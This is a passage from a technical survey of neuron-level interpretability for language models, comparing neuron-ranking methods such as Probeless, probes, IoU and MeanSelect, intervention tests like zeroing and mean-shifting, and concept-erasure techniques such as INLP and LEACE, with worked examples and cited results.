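After the researchers shifted neurons, about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. When they shifted neurons in the reversed order, the output didn't change, so the effect depended on which neurons they shifted.

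Zeroing neurons was ineffective in most combinations. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, few had the correct lemma. Most were common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some combinations, zeroing the supposedly least important neurons first worked better than starting with the most important ones.

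### Why zeroing is a poor test

Redundancy is the most likely reason that zeroing had so little effect. If dozens of neurons encode a word's gender, the rest still indicate it after some are set to zero. Zero may also be neutral between the labels. Neuron 2 in the made-up model averages 1.0 on nouns and −1.0 on verbs, so zero favors neither. Shifting the neuron to −15 strongly indicates a verb and can outweigh the neurons that still indicate a noun.

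Zeroing can also do too much damage when zero is an unusual value for a neuron, as with neuron 1, which is close to 5 on every word. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of ablation: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information and can make the model treat the input as a different one or as something it has never processed.

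To estimate how much spoofing contributes, they replaced a component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's mean output, so most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the percentages may differ for single neurons.

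Replacing activations with their means does not always do less damage than zeroing them. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly more. Zeroing remains common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in its main experiments, but describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats the experiments with means.

In Li and Janson's terms, mean-shifting is deliberate spoofing. It shows that later layers respond to a group of neurons in the expected way, but not that the model depends on those neurons when there is no intervention. Coefficients of up to 8 may also push the neurons to values that never occur naturally.

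Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found a similar contrast when they changed directions in BERT's activation space instead of single neurons. BERT had to choose a verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". One method, INLP, removes the directions that classifiers use to predict the subject's number. Another, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector towards the opposite number. The researchers trained separate probes to measure completeness, or how fully an intervention changed the target property, and how well it preserved another property:

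| Final layer of BERT | Completeness | Other property preserved |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (remove number) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (switch number) | 1.00 | 0.72 |

At most settings, AlterRep also made BERT choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, although its normal accuracy was 98.6%. (Canby and colleagues call the last column of the table "selectivity", which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

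Their explanation is that switching a noun's number has a natural counterpart, since "boy" can become "boys", but English has no version of "boy" without number. A vector with number removed therefore doesn't correspond to any real sentence. This also makes removal hard to measure, because the probes that scored completeness weren't trained on such vectors, which may partly explain INLP's low score.

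Researchers now also shift whole vectors by the difference between two means in large language models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's output towards a concept, in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Their difference-in-means vector is

w = mean of positive examples − mean of negative examples

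The difference-in-means vector w is the quantity behind Probeless for two labels, except that it keeps the sign and uses all neurons together. Detecting a concept involves multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding up the products. Steering the model involves adding a multiple of w to its activations. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's activations.

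### Which ranking finds the neurons a model uses

Antverg and Belinkov compared the three rankings by shifting more and more neurons until the share of predictions with the correct lemma and wrong value levelled off. A better ranking should reach a higher share with fewer neurons. These are some of the results for layer 2 of multilingual BERT, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets:

| | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
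|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for probing with few neurons, did worst here. Probeless, usually the weakest for probing, did best in most cases. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same.

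Redundancy could also produce this reversal. If a greedy search picks one neuron from a group of near-copies and the intervention shifts only that neuron, the other copies still indicate the original label. Probeless tends to rank the copies together, so the intervention shifts them all. The Gaussian ranking may therefore contain neurons that the model uses, but too few from each group to change the output.

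Probeless's lead was smaller in other models. Antverg and Belinkov report results for eight pairs of language and attribute at three layers, which makes 24 cases per model type. The number of cases in which each ranking reached the highest share was:

| | Probeless | Linear | Gaussian | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Models for a single language | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

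In XLM-R, the linear ranking was better for English tense, with 34% in layer 7 compared with 9% for Probeless. Some attributes were hard to change with any ranking. For English number, the best result in multilingual BERT was 17%.

The intervention also favours Probeless. The formula moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two label means, and when an attribute has two labels, Probeless ranks neurons by exactly that difference. For any number of neurons, it therefore picks those that the formula will move furthest, and the largest differences also get the largest coefficients. A larger shift could change more words even if the neurons were no more relevant. This resembles the problem that Antverg and Belinkov had found in earlier work, where the test of a ranking was not independent of the method behind it. One could separate the effect of neuron choice from that of shift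 size by scaling the shifts so that every ranking moves the vectors by the same total distance. The linear ranking's strong results in XLM-R are more impressive because it had no such advantage.

A bigger push would also help explain why Probeless caused more unwanted errors. In the Spanish gender example, 12% of all predictions were wrong in some way other than gender. Antverg and Belinkov interpret this as a sign that Probeless also selects neurons that the model uses for other attributes. This is plausible because a difference in means can come from anything that differs between two groups of words. For example, if masculine nouns in the corpus refer to people more often, a neuron that responds to words for people will get a high score for gender.

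Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) applied the rankings to a practical problem in a follow-up study, *IDANI*. They trained BERT on texts from one domain, such as airline reviews, and tested it on another, such as DVD reviews. They ranked neurons by how well each distinguished the two domains, then shifted the top ones towards the training domain. This helped most with sentences containing words such as "terrorist" and "kidnapped", which suggest a negative review of an airline but may only describe the plot of a film.

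The study covered 52 pairs of domains. With the best settings for each pair, Probeless beat the linear ranking in 47 of them, and the average gains were 1.77 points for Probeless and 0.93 for the linear ranking. However, Antverg and colleagues chose these settings by looking at the test results, which nobody could do in practice. The options also included changing no neurons, so the best setting could never be worse than the original model. Probeless lost its clear advantage when the settings were fixed at 50 neurons and β = 8. Both rankings then gained 0.25 points on average. Probeless improved 21 pairs and harmed 9, while the linear ranking improved 23 and harmed 7.

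### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

Later experiments on other kinds of models also found a gap between encoded and used information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so in "([{}])" it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after each successive bracket. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, but removing the directions that encode depth didn't lower the model's accuracy.

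Accuracy depended on the attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked this connection, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

In further tests, however, the researchers intervened in the attention computation and found that the depth and distance directions do play a role there. Removing information that the model uses may leave accuracy unchanged if other parts of the network can compensate. These models also had only two layers with one attention head each, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

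*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding vectors did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. If single neurons in language models behave similarly, a ranking by probe accuracy will include some neurons that don't affect the model's output and miss some that do.

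## Comparing ranking methods without a correct answer, 2022 to 2023

Antverg and Belinkov's tests favoured different rankings depending on whether they measured encoded or used information. Researchers can't check which ranking is right against an answer key, because nobody can tell what a neuron encodes just by looking at it. Most areas of language technology do have answer keys. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, people label every word in a test text, such as marking "makes" as a present-tense verb, and a tagger's score is the share of words it gets right.

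Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) add in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that there may be no single correct list of neurons for a concept. One neuron can respond to several concepts, and redundancy lets different sets of neurons encode the same concept. Even if experts could label neurons, they would have to repeat the work for every model and concept.

### How the 2022 survey sorted the methods

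The 2022 survey by Sajjad and colleagues divides the methods into five families:

| Family | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visualization | A person reads text coloured by activation | Karpathy and colleagues' quotation neuron |
| Corpus-based | Statistics link activations to concepts | Probeless |
| Probing-based | A trained classifier supplies the ranking | Linguistic Correlation Analysis |
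| Causation-based | Researchers measure a neuron's effect on the model's predictions | Lakretz and colleagues' number neurons |
| Miscellaneous | Clustering, matching neurons across models, generating text that activates a neuron | Cross-model correlation |

The survey also compares the methods by practical attributes, such as whether they need labelled data, require a person to interpret the output, and scale to many neurons. It divides corpus-based methods into concept search, which starts with a neuron and looks for what activates it, and neuron search, which starts with a concept and ranks the neurons.

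Sajjad and colleagues note that Antverg and Belinkov's objection to using a probe to evaluate its own ranking applies to other methods too, since researchers judged visualizations by eye. Because the field had no standard benchmarks, even studies of the same model were not comparable. Sajjad and colleagues also warn that the methods may legitimately produce different lists of neurons. Visualization and corpus-based methods tend to find neurons that respond to something narrow, such as the suffix "-less", whereas probes tend to find groups of neurons for broad concepts such as nouns.

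### The NeuroX library

The 2019 NeuroX program worked with a single translation library and had one method for ranking neurons by concept. Dalvi and colleagues redesigned it in 2023 as a Python library for transformers, with several ranking methods and three modules. The data module extracts activations, merges subwords and can label words automatically. The interpretation module ranks neurons, and the analysis module evaluates and displays the results.

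Every ranking method has the same three main functions, so a user can switch methods without rewriting the rest of the code:

- `train_probe` takes the activations and labels. For methods without a classifier, it just stores them.
- `evaluate_probe` returns a score on test data, which can include a control task with random labels.
- `get_neuron_ordering` returns all the neurons under study, from most to least important.

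NeuroX can use Linguistic Correlation Analysis to rank neurons for one label or overall for all labels. The library also contains linear probes with only an L1 or only an L2 penalty, the Gaussian probe, Probeless, and the IoU and MeanSelect scores. A user can group highly correlated neurons before ranking and keep one from each group, which shortens the search.

To evaluate a ranking, the user can train a new classifier on the top neurons and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier using all neurons. Other options are selectivity, mutual information, ablation of the trained probe's inputs, and lists of the words that most activate a neuron. None of these measures a neuron's effect on the language model's own output, and Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the ranking methods don't either. The library also includes two scores that compare a ranking with rankings from other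 methods, though Dalvi and colleagues caution that these scores don't evaluate a method directly.

### Intersection over union and MeanSelect

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used intersection over union, or IoU, to find a description for a given neuron. They first reduced each activation to "on" or "off" by comparing it with a threshold. The score for neuron n and concept c is then

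IoU(n, c) = (inputs where n is on and c is present) / (inputs where n is on, c is present, or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the neuron is on for exactly the inputs that have the concept, and 0 if the two never coincide. In an image classifier, Mu and Andreas set each neuron's threshold so that it was on for 0.5% of image positions. They also combined labels with AND, OR and NOT. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer description, covering many sports fields but excluding football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. Researchers still build on this score, for example in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025).

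Fan and colleagues reversed the search by fixing a concept and ranking the neurons by their IoU with it. In the made-up model with three nouns and three verbs, a neuron counts as on when its activation is above zero. Neuron 2 is on for all three nouns and no verbs, so its IoU for "noun" is 3/3 = 1. Neuron 3 is on for three nouns and two verbs and scores 3/5 = 0.6. Neuron 1 is on for all six words and scores 3/6 = 0.5, although its average is the same for nouns and verbs. Using a separate threshold for each neuron, as in Mu and Andreas's image experiment, avoids rewarding neurons that are always on. IoU also misses neurons that respond to a concept with low activations. For example, neuron 2 identifies verbs perfectly by being negative, but its IoU for "verb" is zero.

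MeanSelect is Fan and colleagues' own method:

MeanSelect(n, c) = (mean activation on c − mean activation on other words) / (highest − lowest activation on c)

For a single concept, the numerator is the Probeless score. The denominator corrects for the scale of a neuron's activations, which Probeless does not do. For "noun", neuron 2 scores (1 − (−1)) / (1.2 − 0.8) = 5 and neuron 3 scores (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying all of neuron 3's activations by ten would leave its score at 0.5.

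However, the denominator depends on only two extreme values. If the second noun had an activation of 4.8 on neuron 2 instead of 1.2, the score would fall from 5 to 0.8, even though the neuron would still separate nouns from verbs perfectly. Fan and colleagues also print the formula without an absolute value, which, taken literally, puts neurons that respond to a concept with low activations at the bottom of the ranking.

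### Rankings as votes

Fan and colleagues compared six methods: Probeless, IoU, the Gaussian probe, and linear probes with an L1 penalty (Lasso), an L2 penalty (Ridge) or both (the elastic net of Linguistic Correlation Analysis). They applied the methods to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The concepts were 20 part-of-speech tags, ten chunking tags and three semantic tags. For each concept, they compared words with the tag to an equal number of randomly chosen words without it.

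They first showed why a classifier is a poor judge. They trained an unpenalized linear classifier on the top neurons from each ranking and averaged its accuracy over all of BERT's layers and the part-of-speech tags. Guessing would score 50%. Fan and colleagues report these accuracies for five selections:

| Neurons used | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
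| Lasso | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Random choice | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

With 100 randomly chosen neurons, the classifier reached 92% accuracy, only 4 points below Probeless. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's capacity to memorize, but redundancy among neurons could produce the same result. They also conclude that the classifier favours rankings produced by classifiers. The evidence comes mainly from Ridge, since Lasso was never more than a point ahead of Probeless.

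Their alternative was to treat each ranking as a vote. They hypothesized that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one. For each concept and layer, they took the top 10, 30 or 50 neurons from each method. The overlap between methods a and b, with top-neuron sets S_a and S_b, is

o(a, b) = |S_a ∩ S_b| / |S_a ∪ S_b|

The overlap between two methods is again intersection over union, here of their lists of neurons. A method's AvgOverlap score is its mean overlap with all the other methods.

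AvgOverlap ignores the order within each list. The second score, NeuronVote, uses the order to build a joint list from all methods except the one under test. With lists of length s, a neuron gets s points for first place, s − 1 for second, and so on. The s neurons with the most points form the joint list, and NeuronVote is the tested method's overlap with it. (The published formula sorts in ascending order, which would put the least popular neurons first, but the text makes clear that a high place should count for more.)

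Fan and colleagues' conference poster illustrates the problem with two short lists: 17, 53, 1 for Probeless and 53, 77, 17 for the elastic net. Adding a made-up list for Ridge gives three voters:

| | Top three neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 17, 53, 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Elastic net | 53, 77, 17 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 77, 20, 53 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Probeless shares neurons 17 and 53 with the elastic net. Together the two lists contain four different neurons, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Probeless shares only neuron 53 with Ridge, for an overlap of 1/5 = 0.2. Its AvgOverlap is the mean of these two overlaps, 0.35.

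Probeless's NeuronVote score is based on the points that the elastic net and Ridge assign. Neuron 77 gets 2 + 3 = 5, neuron 53 gets 3 + 1 = 4, neuron 20 gets 2 and neuron 17 gets 1, so the joint list is 77, 53 and 20. This list and Probeless's contain five distinct neurons and share one, which gives a score of 0.2. For the elastic net's score, Probeless and Ridge assign the points, and neurons 17, 53 and 77 get three each in total. The elastic net chose the same three neurons, so it gets a perfect score even though it doesn't fully agree with either method. NeuronVote therefore rewards a method for being a good compromise between the others.

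### Which methods agreed

These are the NeuronVote scores for part of speech at layers 1, 6 and 12, averaged over the tags and the three list lengths and rounded to two decimals. Random lists scored about 0.02.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.59 / 0.50 |
| Elastic net | 0.50 / 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.53 / 0.37 |
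| Lasso | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.47 / 0.27 |
| Ridge | 0.33 / 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.45 / 0.46 |
| IoU | 0.34 / 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.32 / 0.34 |
| Gaussian | 0.15 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.14 / 0.15 |

Probeless had the highest average agreement. Fan and colleagues write that it came first across all layers and models, which is true of RoBERTa and XLM-R. In BERT, however, their detailed results show that the elastic net scored slightly higher in 9 of 13 layers, counting the embeddings as one. Probeless matches its average in BERT only because the elastic net does much worse in the last layer.

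Lasso and the elastic net did worse in the last layer of all three models, while Ridge came second there in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues suggest that these last layers contain many highly correlated neurons, which Ridge handles better than methods with an L1 penalty do. MeanSelect, which they tested separately as an example of a new method, also scored lower in the last layer than in layer 6, falling from 0.476 to 0.402 in BERT and from 0.408 to 0.253 in XLM-R.

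According to the paper's abstract, the ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for the pairs that agree best. For part of speech in BERT, only two of the 15 pairs formed by the six methods passed 60%: Probeless and the elastic net (66%), and Lasso and the elastic net (64%). Probeless and Lasso shared 55%, and IoU and Probeless shared at most 30%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian probe did not overlap substantially with any method.

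The percentages are also higher than the overlap formula would give, because they count shared neurons as a fraction of one list. In the worked example, Probeless and the elastic net share two of three neurons, or 67%, but the formula gives 0.5.

### Whether agreement indicates correctness

Fan and colleagues see the agreement between Probeless and the elastic net as significant because the two methods work so differently. They have more in common than it seems. Suppose a linear probe starts with all its weights at zero and has equal numbers of positive and negative words. The rate at which its prediction error falls as a neuron's weight grows is then proportional to

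mean activation on c − mean activation on other words

which is the Probeless score. An L1 penalty holds a weight at zero unless this rate is large enough to outweigh the penalty. As the penalty comes down from a high value, the first neuron to receive any weight is therefore the one that Probeless ranks first. Later choices also depend on which neurons the probe already uses. Both methods favour neurons with large activations too, unless the researcher standardizes the data, so they can agree on a neuron partly because of its scale.

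Fan and colleagues acknowledge a related danger. If most of the voters are similar methods, they form a "lobby" that can outvote a better method that finds different neurons. They propose including many methods with different theoretical foundations, and they consider an entirely different set of neurons more a theoretical possibility than a practical one. But three of their six voters were linear probes, and two of these, Lasso and the elastic net, used the same L1 penalty and differed only in the elastic net's added L2 term.

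The choice of voting methods did influence the scores, but it doesn't explain Probeless's success. Fan and colleagues compared Probeless with the elastic net using every possible panel drawn from the other four methods, and Probeless won with 12 of the 15 panels. The elastic net won with the other three, all of which included Lasso. With Lasso as the only voter, the elastic net led by 0.516 to 0.449. Ridge had the best classifier accuracy but a low vote, and neither result shows whether its neurons are better or worse.

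A few neurons do have a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, each of which gives the score for one class. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used such neurons, in both vision and language models, to test measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. A good measure should give higher values to correct pairs of neuron and concept than to incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, IoU reached 0.81 and the difference in means, which Probeless uses, reached 0.70. Their order was the opposite in Fan and colleagues' vote.

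Oikarinen and colleagues also deleted half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower its score. IoU fell noticeably for 94% of neurons, but the difference in means fell noticeably for only 60%. A random half of the examples has about the same mean as all of them, so the difference hardly changes when the concept is rare. This failure matters less for Fan and colleagues' rankings because they used equal numbers of positive and negative words. They also ranked neurons for a concept, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues judged descriptions of neurons.

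The best score in the test on known neurons, at 0.88, was the correlation between activation and concept. For a yes-or-no label this equals

r = √(p(1 − p)) · (mean on c − mean on other words) / (standard deviation of the neuron)

where p is the share of inputs with the concept. Correlation is therefore a difference in means with a correction for spread, which suggests that the main weakness of the Probeless score is its dependence on scale. MeanSelect has a similar correction, but the standard deviation is less sensitive to a single extreme value than the range is.

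Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, give more direct evidence on agreement. They ranked rows of weights in large language models, where each row produces one output value of a matrix multiplication. They then set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 98 and 830 for two attribution methods, which estimate each row's contribution to a prediction, and about 140,000 for ranking by mean activation. The rows with the lowest mean activation therefore included some that the model needed.

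Poor rankings can still agree with one another. In the attention blocks of this model, three simple rankings, based on weight sizes, activations or both, had an average overlap of about 0.72 with one another. The attribution rankings overlapped by about 0.63 to 0.68. Agreement between the two attribution methods was still useful, since zeroing only the rows that both rated unimportant gave a perplexity of 10.7. However, this set is smaller than either method's own, so zeroing it should do less damage anyway. Eswar and colleagues also found that rows rated important by only one of the two methods carried a stronger signal than the combined ranking.

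Disagreement between rankings also does not prove that one of them is wrong. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a ranking by causal effect and a ranking by information put different neurons first in three models. In each of those models, one neuron classified the inputs as well, or nearly as well, as its whole attention head, and several neurons carried overlapping versions of the same signal. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scoring methods by testing whether the groups of neurons they produce are sufficient and necessary for a model's predictions, rather than by taking a vote among the methods. The results support choosing neurons by both how large their activations are and how sensitive the prediction is to them.

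Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons in their image classifier and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Fan and colleagues concede that none of the six methods explicitly targets such neurons, and that their voting scores don't distinguish them from neurons with a single function. They argue that, even in theory, only the elastic net could find both kinds. But any of the methods can rank the same neuron highly for two concepts, which a researcher could discover by comparing the two lists. The voting scores compare lists for only one concept at a time, so all six methods could agree on a neuron for past-tense verbs without revealing that it also responds to place names.

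## From ranking neurons to erasing concepts

Haider and colleagues compared rankings by switching off the neurons that each one placed first for a concept, then checking whether the model lost that concept and kept the others. This tests whether the model depends on those neurons, which a vote among rankings can't show. The intervention, called concept erasure, is meant to remove one concept from a model while leaving the rest intact.

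Suppose a model M assigns every input x to a concept M(x), as a news classifier assigns stories to sections. Haider and colleagues define the ideal erasure of a target concept c as a changed model M′ with

M′(x) ≠ M(x) if M(x) = c

M′(x) = M(x) if M(x) ≠ c

If the target is sport, every story that the model used to label "sports" must get a different label, while all other stories must keep their old labels, even wrong ones. The concepts in the second line are the auxiliary concepts.

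*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and traces the idea to earlier neuron studies, including those of Dalvi and colleagues and Morcos and colleagues. Real interventions fall short of the ideal, so the paper scores each one by the drop in accuracy on the target minus the average drop on the auxiliary concepts. An intervention that lowers accuracy by 90 points on the target and by an average of 20 on the auxiliary concepts scores 70.

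The definition covers only the model's predictions, so deleting "sports" from the list of possible answers would satisfy it perfectly. Each sports story would get its runner-up label, but nothing inside the model would have changed. Researchers can use erasure to evaluate a ranking only if they change only the neurons selected using that ranking.

In another line of research, a concept counts as erased when no classifier of a given kind can predict it from the activations after the intervention. These methods remove directions in activation space, which usually involve many neurons.

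### Removing directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, the INLP method that Canby and colleagues later tested on verb agreement. It starts with a linear probe for the concept. For two labels, the probe has one list of weights w, and its decision depends only on w · x. Subtracting the part of each vector that lies along w makes this quantity zero for every input:

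x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

The vectors with w · x = 0 form the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name. Suppose a probe on the made-up model with three neurons puts all its weight on neuron 2, so w = (0, 1, 0). The formula then sets neuron 2 to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. Zeroing a neuron is therefore a special case of removing a direction, where the direction lies along one axis.

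One projection is rarely enough. After it removes neuron 2, a new probe can still use neuron 3, whose mean is 2 on nouns and 1 on verbs. INLP trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Before INLP, a linear classifier could separate 7,500 words with a male bias from 7,500 with a female bias without errors. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so most of the information remained in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

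INLP therefore protects only against linear classifiers, and only across the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that after INLP erases gender from a set of biographies, a classifier might still recover it within the subset about nurses.

### Erasing a property to see whether BERT uses it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what a model relies on. They removed a linguistic property from BERT's final vectors, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured the loss of accuracy. Any large change to the vectors could hurt, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. With no words hidden from the model, its accuracy was about 94% before the intervention. The results, in percent, were:

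| | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

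A probe can tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point.

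The result for coarse part-of-speech tags is the most convincing, because removing random directions did little damage. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, since INLP left only 30 of 768 directions and keeping 30 random ones did nearly as much damage.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the word predictor. This fully restored accuracy for coarse tags, so the missing label was enough to explain the drop. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had also removed other information.

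### Making the means equal

INLP removes so many directions because each probe finds only part of the difference between labels. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces the series of probes with a single projection that removes the direction between the two label means. On word vectors, this was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender, and it changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

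*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex measure of error if and only if every label has the same mean vector. These measures include the one linear probes usually minimize.

With a convex error measure, a linear predictor's average error on the nouns is at least its error on the nouns' mean vector, and the same holds for the verbs. So if the two means are equal, the predictor can do no better than giving the same answer every time. Conversely, if the means differ on some neuron, a small weight on that neuron reduces the error.

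This condition is familiar from the neuron rankings. Equal means for all labels is the same as a Probeless score of zero for every neuron. One could reach it by zeroing each neuron with a score above zero, but in a real model that would be nearly all of them. LEACE reaches it with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. For two labels, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d · [ dᵀS⁻¹(x − m) / dᵀS⁻¹d ]

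where d is the difference between the label means, m is the overall mean and S is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction in brackets is a single number, an estimate of how far x leans towards one label, and the formula moves x back along d by that amount. In the made-up model, d = (0, 2, 1) and m = (5.0, 0, 1.5). The noun mean (5.0, 1.0, 2.0) and the verb mean (5.0, −1.0, 1.0) both move to (5.0, 0, 1.5).

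To erase part of speech, which has 18 tags, LEACE removes 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance. This difference affects the results of amnesic probing. Erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was in layer 6, but it's hard to attribute that damage to the missing part-of-speech information when INLP removes hundreds of dimensions.

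The LEACE paper also erases part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to the output of the layers already changed. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method that also equalizes the means, but changes the vectors more than necessary, raised it to 3.24. Using that method alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

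A linear threshold can still partly separate two classes whose means are equal. Neuron 1 in the made-up model averages 5.0 on both nouns and verbs, but its activations vary more on nouns. Calling everything above 5.15 a noun classifies four of the six words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank pairs of examples better than chance after the means are made equal.

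LEACE also doesn't guarantee that other concepts survive. It keeps the total change small, but if gender and profession are correlated in the data, erasing one alters the other. In a test on biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% after LEACE erased gender. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. A newer variant, SPLINCE, protects one chosen label by also requiring that the covariance between the vectors and that label stay the same.

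### Suppressing chosen neurons

Researchers who intervene on single neurons choose them by a score, reduce their activations and observe what the model does. This does not guarantee that a classifier can no longer detect the concept in the model's activations.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for feed-forward neurons in BERT that express one fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model "The capital of Ireland is" with a blank to fill, and scored each neuron by

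attribution = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where a is the neuron's normal activation, P(v) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the value v, and P′ is the slope of that function. The method, known as integrated gradients, adds up the slope as the neuron's value rises from zero to a. The researchers approximated it in 20 steps. For each phrasing of the question they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then discarded any that didn't recur in most phrasings, on the assumption that those respond to wording or syntax.

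About four of the 36,864 neurons remained per fact. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them increased it by 31%. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues chose neurons only by how active they were. Zeroing those reduced the probability by 1.5%.

The researchers selected neurons by roughly the effect they later measured when they zeroed them, so the zeroing result is not fully independent evidence. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is exactly the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. Doubling the activations is a better test, because the score doesn't involve any activation above a.

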